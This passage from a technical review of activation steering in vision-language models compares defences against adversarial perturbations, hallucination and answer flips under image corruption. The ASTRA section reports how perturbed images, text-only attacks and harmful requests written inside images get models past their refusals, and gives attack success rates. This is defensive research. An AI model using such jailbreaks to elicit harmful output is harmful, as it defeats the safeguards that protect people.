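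The shift hardly restored the clean activation. In ViT-B/16, it raised the cosine between the attacked image's activation and its clean counterpart only from 0.347 to 0.374. Greater confidence corrected some answers without undoing much of the displacement. This probably also explains why DBD did so much better on Caltech101, a set of images of everyday objects, where Jang and colleagues measured 98.8% accuracy under attack for DBD and 76.6% for T-VSS. On a CLIP network already trained against attacks, DBD scored 60.9% and T-VSS 62.4%, and DBD reduced clean accuracy from 79.3% to 70.9%. Jang and colleagues had not readjusted DBD's threshold for this network, so its gate does not seem to transfer well without recalibration.

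### Perturbations that elicit harmful text

A perturbed image can also make a vision-language model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. *Steering Away from Harm* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2024) uses a steering method called ASTRA to defend against this. ASTRA aims to prevent harmful answers and does not try to restore the correct description of the image.

Wang and colleagues estimate the steering vector v from only 16 attacked images. For each image, they mask random sets of image tokens and use a linear model to find the 15 tokens that contribute most to compliance. They then set v to the average difference between activations with and without these tokens. The method compares each image with a partly masked copy of itself, so it needs no clean original.

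During generation, ASTRA changes the activations of newly written tokens at one middle layer of the language model:

h′ = h − α·max(|h|·cos(h − h₀, v), 0)·v/|v|

Here h₀ is the average activation for ordinary images and questions. Subtracting it stops a shared offset from distorting the angles, as centring does in image classifiers. The maximum acts as a gate, like the one-sided rule used against written words in CLIP. When the gate is open, the correction is proportional to the cosine.

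Against perturbations of at most 16 brightness levels out of 255, ASTRA reduced attack success from 67.3% to 6.1% in Qwen2-VL, from 44.6% to 9.1% in MiniGPT-4 and from 51.8% to 4.6% in LLaVA-v1.5. With random vectors, attack success in Qwen2-VL was still 64.6%. It was 50.0% without h₀ and 46.8% when each attacked image was compared with an empty image instead of a masked copy, so both refinements were necessary. Scores on two general benchmarks changed by between −2.1 and +1.2 points, but the benchmarks had only 100 and 200 questions and could easily miss a small loss.

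The vector also reduced the success of attacks that involve no perturbation. The success rate of a text-only attack fell from 81.8% to 30.9% in Qwen2-VL and from 92.7% to 14.6% in LLaVA-v1.5. When the harmful request was written in the image, the rate fell from 43.8% to 11.3% in MiniGPT-4 but only from 38.8% to 33.8% in Qwen2-VL. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector represents harmfulness itself, regardless of how an attack produces it. There is no obvious equivalent vector for misclassification, because different perturbations lead to different wrong classes.

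### Before or inside the language model

DBD and T-VSS correct the output of an image network, while ASTRA acts inside a language model. Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) traced perturbations through Qwen2.5-VL-7B in *Corrupted but Correct* to find out which stage determines whether a perturbation succeeds. The model's image encoder passes patch activations to a merger, which combines them into fewer tokens for a 28-layer language decoder. They perturbed 200 photographs to elicit the caption "A coconut." and classed 38 as susceptible, 153 as resistant and 9 as intermediate.

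Applying the model's final readout to the image tokens at each stage gives the rank of "coconut" among 152,064 vocabulary entries. At the merger, the perturbation moved the word up by an average of 5,724 places for susceptible images and 3,619 for a sample of 50 resistant ones. By the last decoder layer, the word was still 3,754 places higher than normal for the susceptible images, but 1,580 places lower for the resistant ones. The shift for the resistant images changed from upward to downward around layers 15 to 18.

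Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the encoder disturbs all images by a similar amount, and that the decoder then amplifies or suppresses the disturbance. The claim about the decoder is only partly right, since the shift for susceptible images shrank between the merger and the last layer. The encoder may also matter more than they suggest, because its shift was over 50% larger for susceptible images than for resistant ones, and they had defined resistant images as those on which an attack against the encoder alone fell short.

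Another of their measurements looks faulty. After the word "A", the rank of "coconut" was 3,488 for all 200 photographs, with and without the perturbation. The contents of a photograph should affect the rank, so the images may not have reached the model in that test.

If the decoder suppresses most disturbances, a correction at the merger would often change images that don't need it, but it would reach the image tokens before the decoder processes them. A correction after layer 18 could target the disturbances that persist, but by then the decoder may have copied wrong information into the answer tokens. Arokiaraj and colleagues favour a detector between the merger and the decoder. A linear classifier on the merger's output separated susceptible from resistant images with an AUC of 0.858, but the labels depended partly on the same activations, which may inflate the figure.

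As with noise in SigLIP, a disturbance that can be read at some layer cannot necessarily be corrected there. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) describes three vision-language models whose middle layers encode correct answers that the models do not give. Patching those layers did not reliably change the output. Arokiaraj and colleagues could not patch Qwen2.5-VL, so their ranks show where the disturbance is visible but not where removing it would restore the caption.

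## One shared correction for all image tokens in vision-language models

An image classifier usually computes its answer from a single vector, so a correction only has to repair that one. In a vision-language model, the image encoder passes hundreds or thousands of vectors to a language model, which can use any of them to answer a question. The simplest way to steer such a model is to estimate one correction in advance and apply it to these vectors for every image. Researchers have found that this reduces invented details in image descriptions, with some drawbacks, but recovers little of the performance lost to noise, blur and similar corruptions.

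### From patches to image tokens

In Qwen2.5-VL, a typical example, the encoder cuts the image into patches of 14×14 pixels and computes an activation for each one. The merger then joins the activations of four neighbouring patches end to end. It converts the result into an image token, a vector of the same length as the language model's text tokens (*Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025). An image of 896×896 pixels has 4,096 patches and becomes 1,024 image tokens. Most other models have a similar component, called the projector.

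The language model receives the image tokens and the question as one sequence. Its attention heads can pick out a single token, such as one showing a distant traffic light, even if that token would barely change an average over the whole image. The image encoder does not use the question, so a correction inside it can apply to every question about the image.

### Steering towards the average of masked copies

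An early method of this kind dealt with hallucination, in which a model describes objects or details that are not in the image. Liu, Ye and colleagues found that adding slight noise to images made about 15% of the encoder's features vary strongly (*Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*, 2024). Averaging the features over many noisy copies of an image reduced hallucination, although noise alone increased it. But averaging requires running the encoder on every copy, and it loses detail.

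Their method, VTI (visual and textual intervention), therefore estimates the effect of averaging in advance. The visual half has four steps:

1. Make 50 copies of an example image with randomly masked patches, run them through the encoder, and average their activations at each layer and token position.
2. Subtract the activation of the original image, which gives the shift mean(h_masked) − h.
3. Repeat this for all the example images and, for each layer and position, compute the first principal direction d of the shifts, the one that captures most of them.
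4. For every new image, replace h with h + αd at every layer and position of the encoder.

The vectors differ between positions but are the same for every image. VTI also has a textual half, which adds vectors to the language model's activations. These vectors come from the differences between correct captions and captions with invented objects.

Two details of the set-up are unclear. Liu and colleagues describe masking "a few patches", but they list a mask ratio of 0.99, which would hide almost the entire image unless the ratio is the share of patches kept. They used 50 example images, but the conference version, *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering* (Liu, Ye and Zou, 2025), gives the number as both 50 and 80.

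In the main test, two models described 500 photographs in detail. Recall is the share of objects in the photographs that the descriptions mention.

| Model | Steering | Descriptions with invented objects | Invented objects among those mentioned | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | none | 51.0% | 15.2% | 75.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | visual half | 43.2% | 12.7% | 78.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | textual half | 41.0% | 12.9% | 78.3% |
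| LLaVA-1.5 | both | 35.8% | 11.1% | 76.8% |
| InstructBLIP | none | 54.0% | 18.1% | 71.1% |
| InstructBLIP | visual half | 49.1% | 12.1% | 72.5% |
| InstructBLIP | textual half | 48.7% | 14.2% | 72.1% |
| InstructBLIP | both | 43.4% | 11.8% | 70.1% |

The visual half of the method helped by itself, and using both halves helped more. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, the full method raised accuracy from 79.8% to 86.5% in LLaVA-1.5, from 76.3% to 81.8% in InstructBLIP and from 83.5% to 85.2% in Qwen-VL.

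All of these tests used ordinary photographs. The only evidence about corruption is that VTI made the encoder's features vary less between copies of an image altered by different masks, blur, noise, brightness changes or distortion. This is weak evidence of protection, because features that vary less are not necessarily closer to those of the clean image. Adding the same vector to every copy also leaves the differences between them unchanged at the layer where it is added, so the reduction must arise in later layers.

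### Lost skills and shorter descriptions

Later evaluations found side effects. *REVIS* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested VTI on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with both the visual and textual interventions on. In descriptions of up to 64 tokens, the share with invented objects fell from 14% to 9%. With a limit of 512 tokens, it rose from 31% to 35%, but the test used only 100 images, so the increase amounts to four descriptions.

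The loss of general ability was much clearer. On MM-Vet, a set of open-ended questions that combine skills such as recognition, reading and arithmetic, the model's total score fell from 70.2 to 56.4. Recognition fell from 65.7 to 48.5 and knowledge from 58.6 to 39.9, while mathematics rose slightly. The size of the loss depends heavily on the model, as the total score fell by only about three points in LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT.

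Wu and colleagues also report a collapse at high strength, using their own vector rather than VTI's. They computed it as the average difference between the language model's activations with and without the image when it processes the same correct caption. Performance fell quickly once α exceeded 0.5. At about 0.7, the model produced endless repetitions or nothing, and the hallucination score fell to zero because an empty description contains no invented objects.

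They attribute the collapse to an overlap between this vector and the direction in which activations move when the model guesses without an image. Their method, REVIS, removes the overlap by projection and steers a single layer. A gate applies the steering only when the activation points too far away from the purified vector. But when they removed the gate, the purified vector made LLaVA-1.5 repeat one word endlessly, so the overlap cannot be the only cause of such collapses.

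Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, examined how VTI changes the text that models write. In LLaVA-1.5, it lowered the share of descriptions with invented objects from 48.8% to 40.7%, but it also made the descriptions 19% shorter, and shorter descriptions give a model fewer opportunities to invent something. In Qwen-VL, the share fell from 38.7% to 31.4% and the length by 15%.

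To find out why the descriptions were shorter, they gave the steered and unsteered models the same text and measured how the score for ending it compared with that of the best other continuation. Steering made ending more likely throughout. Because the text was identical, the change cannot be a by-product of having fewer things to describe.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by splitting the steering direction into a part related to hallucination and a part that changes the writing in other ways. Random masking produces both. Averaging over many images removes effects specific to each image but keeps every change that masking causes consistently, including unwanted ones. The argument is plausible, although they did not measure the two parts separately. Their alternative, MESA, trains a perturbation of the image tokens that encourages hallucination and otherwise preserves the model's word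 probabilities, then uses it to compute a direction for steering the language model. In LLaVA-1.5, MESA lowered the share of descriptions with invented objects to 31.0% and shortened the descriptions by only 5%.

Neither paper reports results for VTI's visual half alone, so the textual half may have caused much of the damage. In the original experiments, the visual half shortened descriptions by 9% to 10% but raised recall, so it did more than make the models write less.

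### A test on fifteen corruptions

Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, tested whether a shared correction restores answers lost to corruption. They ran three models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on RealWorldQA, a set of 765 multiple-choice questions about everyday scenes, many of them on roads. They applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to the images at the highest severity.

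Their main correction, Gaussian-AcT, changes each entry of an activation to

h′ = μ_clean + (σ_clean/σ_corrupted)·(h − μ_corrupted)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that entry over many images. Without the ratio, this would be FOA's activation shifting. The clean values are stored in advance, and the corrupted ones come from a running average over the stream, updated after every 16 images. Piórczyński and colleagues computed separate values for each token position and applied the correction at several encoder layers and at the projector. Every corruption had its own stream, so the test does not cover mixtures or transfer from one corruption to another.

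They also tried a weighted version, which fully corrects the layer whose averages have moved furthest from the clean ones and does not correct the layer whose averages have moved least. The last column gives the recovery with weighting.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Unweighted correction | Weighted correction | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 62.5% | 54.4% | +0.8 points | +1.0 points | 12% |
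| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.6% | 53.3% | −1.7 points | +1.1 points | 9% |
| Ovis2-4B | 69.4% | 59.0% | +1.6 points | +1.6 points | 15% |

The weighting helps mainly by switching off the correction in deeper layers. Results were poor except on reduced contrast, where the weighted correction recovered about 58% of the lost accuracy in InternVL3 and 65% in Ovis2, but only 20% in Qwen2.5-VL. Averaged over the models, it raised accuracy by 5.7 points on contrast, 3.2 on defocus blur and 2.6 on fog, but by less than one point on each kind of noise. Accuracy on JPEG-compressed images fell by 1.1 points.

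The accuracy figures do not support Piórczyński and colleagues' conclusion that the method works for image classifiers but does not carry over to vision-language models. As in vision-language models, NEO's recovery in an image classifier was small overall and much higher for contrast than for noise.

### More elaborate corrections

Piórczyński and colleagues tested other versions of the correction at a single layer, in case the original was failing only because it was too simple. Computing the averages beforehand from the full test set made almost no difference. Using one set of averages for all positions gave smaller gains, 0.1 to 0.9 points compared with 0.9 to 1.3 for separate positions. A version that also corrected the correlations between entries did no better than Gaussian-AcT.

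They then tested corrections that used information no deployed system would have. They trained maps on clean and corrupted versions of 500 images to predict each token's clean activation from its corrupted one, and tested the maps on the other 265 images. A linear map lowered accuracy at most layers. When a corrupted activation could correspond to several clean ones, the linear map predicts something close to their average, which lacks the detail that distinguishes them. A small neural network did better, but even at its best layer it recovered only about 9%, 21% and 24% of the lost accuracy in the three models.

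This network can apply a different correction to every token, but it bases each correction on that token alone. Its limited success suggests that a corrupted token often lacks the information needed to correct it, and that this information would have to come from the rest of the image.

The encoder is still a suitable place for a correction. For 200 images with Gaussian noise, Piórczyński and colleagues moved every token in one layer of Qwen2.5-VL part of the way towards its own clean activation. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the distance moved, so moving halfway recovered about half of the lost accuracy. They also tried replacing only some of the corrupted activations in the encoder's last layer with clean ones. To recover half of the lost accuracy, they had to replace about a third of the patches, or 60% of the entries in every patch. Choosing patches with large or highly variable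 activations worked no better than choosing at random, so a defender cannot simply repair a few important tokens.

### How much of the shift a shared correction can remove

In the first section's account of steering, the average squared displacement consists of |v|², which subtracting v removes, and a remainder. With many tokens per image, the remainder can be divided further. Let dᵢₜ be the shift that the corruption causes in token t of image i. Let v be the average shift over all tokens and images, vₜ the average at position t over all images, and mᵢ the average over all tokens of image i. Then

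mean |dᵢₜ|² = |v|² + mean |vₜ − v|² + mean |mᵢ − v|² + mean |rᵢₜ|²

where rᵢₜ = dᵢₜ − vₜ − mᵢ + v is what remains for the individual token. The equation is exact, because the cross terms cancel when summed over images and positions. It gives an upper limit for each type of fixed correction.

| Correction | Removable part of the squared shift | Measured size |
|---|---|---|
| One vector for all tokens of all images | \|v\|² | up to 30% for noise and contrast in an early layer, near zero in deep layers |
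| One vector per position, the same for all images | the above and mean \|vₜ − v\|² | slightly more |
| One vector per position, plus one for each image | the above and mean \|mᵢ − v\|² | slightly more again |
| A separate vector for every token of every image | everything | 100% |

The token-specific remainder made up most of the shift at every layer of all three models. For JPEG compression, motion blur and elastic distortion, it was almost the entire shift even in an early layer. A correction with one vector per position, like the visual half of VTI, could therefore remove only a small part of the shift.

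Even the 30% figure overstates what a shared vector can achieve. Removing 30% of the squared shift leaves √0.7, or about 84%, of the shift's length. If accuracy depends on the remaining distance in the same way as when the tokens were moved towards their clean values, this would recover about 16% of the lost accuracy.

Removing a corruption subspace with several directions would not help much either, because the shifts spread over nearly all the directions of the activation space. Piórczyński and colleagues measured this spread with the effective rank, which is high when no small group of directions captures most of the variation. They did not test subspace removal, though, and a few directions can affect the answers out of proportion to their share of the shift, as in the blood-cell classifier.

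The decomposition explains why the gains were small overall, but not why they differed between corruptions. Noise and contrast both have a large shared part, but only contrast improved much. Fog and defocus blur improved more than noise despite having a small shared part. Some of these gains may come from the factor σ_clean/σ_corrupted, which spreads out activations that contrast reduction, fog or blur has compressed. The limits in the table do not cover this effect because they apply only to adding fixed vectors.

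### Pooled and token-level shifts

Many classifiers average an image's tokens, or gather them into a CLS token, before they read the answer. This pooling greatly increases the shared shift's proportion of the total. Suppose an image has 1,024 tokens, and each shifts by the same vector of length 1 plus an independent random vector of length 3. The shared vector accounts for 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, of each token's squared shift. Averaging the tokens largely cancels the random vectors and reduces their squared length to 9/1,024, or about 0.009, so the shared vector then accounts for over 99% of the squared shift.

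Real encoders show the same reversal. After pooling, the shifts of different images pointed in similar directions, and the shared part made up most of the squared shift at nearly every layer. Individual tokens also contain the shared vector v, so Piórczyński and colleagues overstate the case when they write that there is "no shared direction to remove" at the level of tokens. In each token, v is small compared with the other shifts, but averaging shrinks those shifts and leaves v unchanged, so v is large compared with what remains. Removing v helps a linear readout of the average, but a language model still receives every token with its own error.

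Models differ in how much they pool image patches before the language model processes them. Gemma 3 averages blocks of 16 patches, so an 896×896 image becomes 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). In the example above, averaging 16 independent errors would raise the shared part from 10% to 64%. The real effect would be smaller because neighbouring patches probably have similar errors. A shared correction might still work better in Gemma 3 than in the three models tested.

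### Scene types and detailed questions

To compare the two ways of reading an image, Piórczyński and colleagues averaged the projector's output over all tokens of each picture. They sorted the 765 pictures into five scene types, such as "open road" and "night drive", and trained a linear probe to recognise the type from the averages of clean pictures. Averaged over the three models, the probe classified 94.5% of clean pictures correctly but 57.6% of corrupted ones. Applying Gaussian-AcT to the averages of corrupted pictures raised their accuracy to 84.0%, recovering about 72% of the lost accuracy. The recovery was 82% for noise and 36% for motion blur.

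They then fitted a correction of the same form at the same place, applied it to every token, and had the language models answer the RealWorldQA questions. The correction recovered −4%, 4% and −1% of the lost accuracy in the three models. The pooled activations evidently still contain the scene type, and restoring their mean and spread makes the scene type readable again without improving the answers.

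The two tests differ in task as well as in pooling. A scene type shows in most of an image's tokens, while a question may depend on a small sign. Asking the language models for the scene type would separate the effect of pooling from the difficulty of the task, but the paper reports no such test. The probe is also an unusually favourable case, because the five scene types come from clusters in the same pooled activations that the correction repairs. Here the correction repaired noise better than any other corruption, whereas centring barely helped with noise in ImageNet classifiers, which have to distinguish 1,000 classes.

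Applying the correction at the projector also puts the language models at a disadvantage. Even for contrast changes, correcting the tokens there recovered only −8%, 16% and 0% of the loss, whereas corrections that included earlier layers had recovered over half in two of the models. By the time the activations reach the projector, the encoder has turned much of a uniform change in the image into errors that differ from token to token.

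### Corrections that remain possible

Given these results, a shared correction of image tokens looks unpromising for noise, blur, weather and compression, at least in small models at high severity. Steering might still work for corruptions that put the same pattern in the same place in every image. A fixed watermark or trigger should shift the tokens it covers in much the same way each time, so one vector per position could remove a large part of the shift. Such vectors recovered most of the accuracy lost to backdoor triggers in image classifiers. Nobody has yet measured the four parts of the shift for such patterns in a vision-language model.

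Estimating a new vector from each image would help less than one might expect. The decomposition shows that even the ideal vector for an image removes only slightly more of the shift if it is the same for all the image's tokens. Methods such as T-VSS, which look for a shift that makes the predictions more confident, face a further difficulty. On clean images, Qwen2.5-VL's confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.684, and with Gaussian noise this fell to 0.588, not far above chance. Making the model more confident would then often strengthen a wrong answer. (Telling the models that the image might be degraded did not help either. It changed average accuracy by half a point at most.)

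A correction could also repair each token using the tokens around it. In *Robust Vision-Language Models via Manifold-Adversarial Adapters*, Li, Xiao and colleagues do this by training small modules inserted into every layer of an otherwise unchanged image encoder. The modules combine information from neighbouring tokens and learn from pairs of clean and degraded images. This method requires training and no longer steers with a fixed vector.

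Training the modules only to bring corrupted activations closer to the clean ones succeeded but lowered the model's performance. Li and colleagues suggest that the corrected activations no longer resembled any the language model had learned to process. They therefore added a second network to distinguish corrected activations from clean ones, and trained the modules to make it classify corrected activations as clean. The score on degraded images then rose from 58.79 to 59.39. This benchmark probably left little room for improvement, since a simpler version of the modules scored only 60.12 on what appear to be the undamaged images.

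This need not contradict the finding that accuracy rises steadily as tokens move towards their clean activations. In that experiment each token moved towards its own clean activation, which a trained module can only estimate. An estimate that averages several possibilities can be close to the right activation and still lack the detail needed for the answer, as with the linear map.

Piórczyński and colleagues corrected only the encoder and the projector. Steering inside the language model could act on the few activations that determine the answer instead of on a thousand image tokens. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) does this with a gate and a small subspace estimated from cases in which a slight change to the image reversed the answer.

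## Answers that flip after slight changes to an image

A vision-language model can change its answer when an image is altered in a way people would hardly notice. Such models often write out their reasoning before answering, and each word influences the words that follow. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues) describes how Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, reasoned about two nearly identical photographs of a robot. The two texts matched word for word until one continued with "a new task" and the other with "another task", and they ended with different predictions of what the robot would do next.

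Jung and colleagues use the term "answer flip" for cases where a slight change to an image changes a model's answer. Their method, FlipDir, is meant to undo flips by steering the language model as it writes, but only at steps where the two most likely words have almost equal probability. They also built VisFlip, a benchmark that measures how many flips a method undoes and how many other answers it changes.

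### How often answers flip

Jung and colleagues first tested four models on the physics questions in M3CoT, a set of science questions that include images and require several steps of reasoning. They made each image slightly brighter (37% to 57% more light) or darker (27% to 36% less), a change of about half a stop in camera terms.

| Model | Correct on original images | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
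| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% |

The flip rates are high partly because Jung and colleagues drew 15 exposure shifts per image, and a question appears to count as flipped if any of them changed the answer. If all questions were equally likely to flip, Qwen3-VL-8B would reach its 47.6% flip rate with only about 4% of individual shifts changing an answer. That share would be higher if flips were concentrated in certain questions.

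In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) made 27 variants of each image, for example by moving it a few pixels sideways, cropping it slightly or adding a line of distracting text. In five open models, 4% to 9% of the variants changed the answer, but 23% to 52% of the images had at least one variant that did.

Closed models such as GPT-5.5 can give different answers to the same question, so some of their flips may not be caused by the change to the image. The open models ran without random sampling, which rules out this variation. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), changing the examples in the prompt altered 11.4% of GPT-5.5's judgements, but this was only 1.2 to 1.3 times the disagreement between runs with an unchanged prompt. Jung and colleagues report no such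 repeat runs, so it is unclear how many of GPT-5.5's 41 flips the exposure shift caused. Qwen3-VL-8B also flipped on 31 of those 41 questions, but this overlap doesn't show that the exposure shift caused GPT-5.5's flips, since difficult questions are probably prone to both image-related and random flips.

### Measuring recovery and preservation separately

Accuracy can hide flips because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right offset each other. When Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) moved images slightly in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, a small Qwen model's answers changed from right to wrong 694 times and from wrong to right 618 times. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) had already proposed counting flips in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, after finding that compressed language models could match the accuracy of the originals while giving different answers.

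The same happens with text. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put meaningless words in front of questions and found that GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on four benchmarks. But the model's chance of answering an individual question correctly changed by 1.4 to 4.9 points on average, after they subtracted an estimate of the variation between repeated runs.

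VisFlip therefore compares each answer with the model's own original answer, whether that was right or wrong. For every model and corruption, it divides the test images into three groups and measures a different quantity in each:

- C, the share of original images on which the steered model still gives its original answer.
- N, the same share for altered images that had not changed the answer.
- F, the share of answer-changing images on which steering brings the original answer back.

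C and N measure preservation, and F measures recovery. Jung and colleagues combine them in a harmonic mean:

H = 3 / (1/C + 1/N + 1/F)

An unsteered model has an H of zero because it recovers nothing, even though it preserves everything. The ordinary average would give it 66.7%, more than several of the steered models below. The harmonic mean therefore gives no credit for doing nothing, but it also gives recovery a lot of weight, even where flips are rare.

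The benchmark combines three sets of questions with three image corruptions each. Images in the physics questions have shifts in exposure or white balance, or two rounds of JPEG compression. Those in Robo2VLM, a set of questions about robots handling objects, have exposure shifts, lens smudges or motion blur. Those in GMAI-MMBench, a medical set, have changes in display contrast, slight defocus or rotations of 1.5 to 4 degrees. Testing each combination on two models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, gives 18 settings.

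### A subspace estimated from flips

FlipDir starts with a search for images on which the model flips. A program alters each calibration image at random until it finds one variant that changes the answer and one that does not. It gives up after 15 variants without a flip. About 41% of the searches succeeded, and the 18 settings together required roughly 353,000 runs of the models. The method then has four steps:

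1. Pair each original image with its answer-changing variant, using at most one pair per image. This gave between 120 and 1,039 pairs per setting.
2. Run the model on both images with the same question. At one layer of the language model, take the difference between the activations of the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything.
3. Apply SVD to the differences and keep the first eight directions.
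4. While the model writes an answer about a new image, remove part or all of the current token's component in this subspace, provided the gate is open.

Unlike the SVD on blood-cell images, this one does not subtract the average difference first, so a shift common to all images can become one of the eight directions.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, on robot scenes with lens smudges, the eight directions captured about half of the total squared difference, compared with the 4.7% expected if the differences were random numbers. Image tokens showed no such concentration, but the last prompt token can draw on the whole image and question, so it may behave more like a pooled activation. However, random numbers are a weak baseline, because language-model activations generally vary far more along some directions than others, even without corruption.

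The subspace comes from differences at the end of the prompt, but steering applies to words written later. Jung and colleagues checked whether activations had a larger component in the subspace at the tokens where two answers diverged. The AUC was 0.55, barely above chance, so the subspace is of little use for deciding when to steer.

For each setting, Jung and colleagues used separate validation images to choose one of three layers and a strength of 0.5 or 1. In seven of the nine Qwen settings, the best choice was the last layer, 36. Steering there cannot repair the model's processing of the image, because no later layers can use the corrected activation. It only changes the scores of the possible next words, and it affects the rest of the text through the word the model picks.

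### A gate for nearly tied words

The gate depends on the margin, which is the difference in probability between the two most likely next tokens. If the model gives "a" a probability of 0.45 and "another" 0.40, the margin is 0.05, and a small shift could reverse their order.

Jung and colleagues looked for where flips begin by comparing the next-token predictions for original and altered images, given the same preceding words. They marked a token as divergent whenever the predictions differed, and continued both texts with the same word. The margin was below 0.3 for 93.0% of the 2,775 divergent tokens and for 11.7% of the 88,071 others. The gate therefore opens when the margin falls below 0.3 and stays open until the margin exceeds 0.7, which prevents it from switching on and off at every word.

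Most tokens with a low margin are harmless because divergent tokens are so rare. The two percentages correspond to about 2,600 divergent tokens and 10,300 others, so only about one in five tokens with a margin below 0.3 is divergent. These counts come from texts that flipped, and the proportion must be lower in texts that did not.

Disturbances of any kind can change a model's choice between nearly tied words. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran language models in two number formats that round differently. Between 49% and 100% of the texts differed between formats, and they began to differ where the top two tokens were almost tied. Recomputing only the final readout at higher precision, and only at those near-ties, made up to 36% more of the texts identical, though it did not help in some models. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a small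 gap between the top two options predicted which multiple-choice answers would change when the options were reordered, with an AUC of about 0.85.

The margin is a sensible guide here because the aim is to reverse a close choice between words. It may be a poor guide when steering is meant to change a model's tone. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) tested steering a fixed share of tokens to reduce toxicity or induce an emotion. When that share was small, steering the tokens furthest from the desired behaviour had two to three times the effect of steering uncertain tokens. Choosing uncertain tokens worked about as well as choosing at random.

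FlipDir always runs the model once without steering to obtain the margin. If the gate is open, it then repeats the calculation from the steered layer upwards. The gate was open for 11% to 26% of tokens, and Jung and colleagues estimate that the repeats add 8% to the computation on average. The estimate assumes that the program reuses the activations below the steered layer, since otherwise each repeat is a full pass. FlipDir took longer than LEAD, a competing method, in six of the nine Qwen settings. On science questions with exposure shifts, FlipDir took 254 seconds per original image and LEAD took 92, but the times are only a rough guide because several programs shared each GPU.

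### Results on robot scenes and science questions

Jung and colleagues compared FlipDir with three other methods that leave the weights unchanged. VTI steers towards the average of masked copies of the image. VCD runs the model on the image and a distorted copy at every step and contrasts the two predictions. LEAD, from *Thinking in Uncertainty* (2026), changes how the model reasons at uncertain steps and adds a vector that directs it back to the image.

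| Setting | Method | Original images, answer kept (C) | Unflipped variants, answer kept (N) | Flipped variants, answer recovered (F) | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, robot scenes, motion blur | VTI | 90.2% | 90.7% | 55.3% | 74.6 |
| | VCD | 91.1% | 89.4% | 63.8% | 79.3 |
| | LEAD | 96.1% | 94.1% | 47.9% | 71.6 |
| | FlipDir | 93.2% | 93.0% | 67.0% | 82.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B, science, exposure | VTI | 39.2% | 34.9% | 31.7% | 35.0 |
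| | VCD | 66.4% | 66.2% | 42.4% | 55.8 |
| | LEAD | 63.0% | 66.4% | 47.8% | 57.9 |
| | FlipDir | 70.2% | 69.1% | 50.0% | 61.6 |

On the blurred robot scenes, FlipDir recovered two thirds of the flipped answers and changed about 7% of the others. It did much worse with Gemma-3-12B on the science questions, where steering changed about 30% of the answers to clean images in the exposure-shift and JPEG-compression tests, and 26% in the white-balance tests. Gemma-3-12B is unstable on these questions even without steering, so many of its answers may depend on a choice between words with nearly equal probabilities.

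FlipDir had the highest H in all 18 settings. It led the best competitor in each by 0.5 to 6.3 points, with an average of 2.8. Several details make this small lead less conclusive. The motion-blur test contained only 94 flipped images, of which FlipDir recovered 63 and VCD 60. Jung and colleagues chose FlipDir's layer and strength separately for each setting but ran VTI and LEAD with their recommended settings. They also report that recomputing the subspace on a GPU can change H by several points, even when the new subspace matches the old one to within a millionth, because tiny differences decide near ties. One such change could be larger than the average lead.

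The results for VCD and LEAD also make it unclear how much recovery depends on the directions. Neither method estimates how the corruption moves the activations, yet VCD recovered 63% to 66% of Qwen3-VL-8B's flips on robot scenes. Successful searches for flips in these scenes took about nine variants on average, so a flip is often an exception among many variants that don't change the answer. When the top candidates for a word are nearly tied, almost any disturbance might therefore return the model to its more usual answer. A random subspace of eight directions would test this, as random directions did for T-VSS, but Jung and colleagues don't report such a control. They also don't compare FlipDir with a majority vote over several slightly altered copies of the image.

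### Pair selection, gate and rank

The best evidence that the directions matter comes from the choice of pairs. Variants that flipped the answer moved Gemma-3-12B's activations about as far as variants that did not (15.2 and 15.6 units on average), so any difference must lie in the direction of the shift. Jung and colleagues estimated the subspace in three ways and left everything else unchanged:

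| Difference used for the subspace | Robot scenes, exposure | Medical images, display contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped variant minus original | 73.4 | 70.0 |
| Unflipped variant minus original | 61.5 | 67.9 |
| Flipped variant minus unflipped variant | 68.8 | 64.6 |

The values are H for Gemma-3-12B. Selecting pairs that flipped improved H by 12 points on the robot scenes but only two on the medical images. The third version did worse than the first in both settings, although in principle it should isolate what distinguishes a flip from a harmless change. One reason may be that the two variants differ in two random alterations instead of one, which makes their difference noisier.

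The gate improved H by 1.5 to 9.0 points in all six settings that Jung and colleagues tested. Without it, FlipDir would have scored below the best competing method in five of them. FlipDir both preserved and recovered more answers with the gate. For Qwen3-VL-8B with lens smudges, recovery rose from 52.3% to 66.3% when steering was limited to uncertain steps. Steering at every step apparently disrupts the reasoning enough to create new errors. The comparison does not show that the margin selects the right steps, because steering the same number of randomly chosen steps might also have reduced the disruption.

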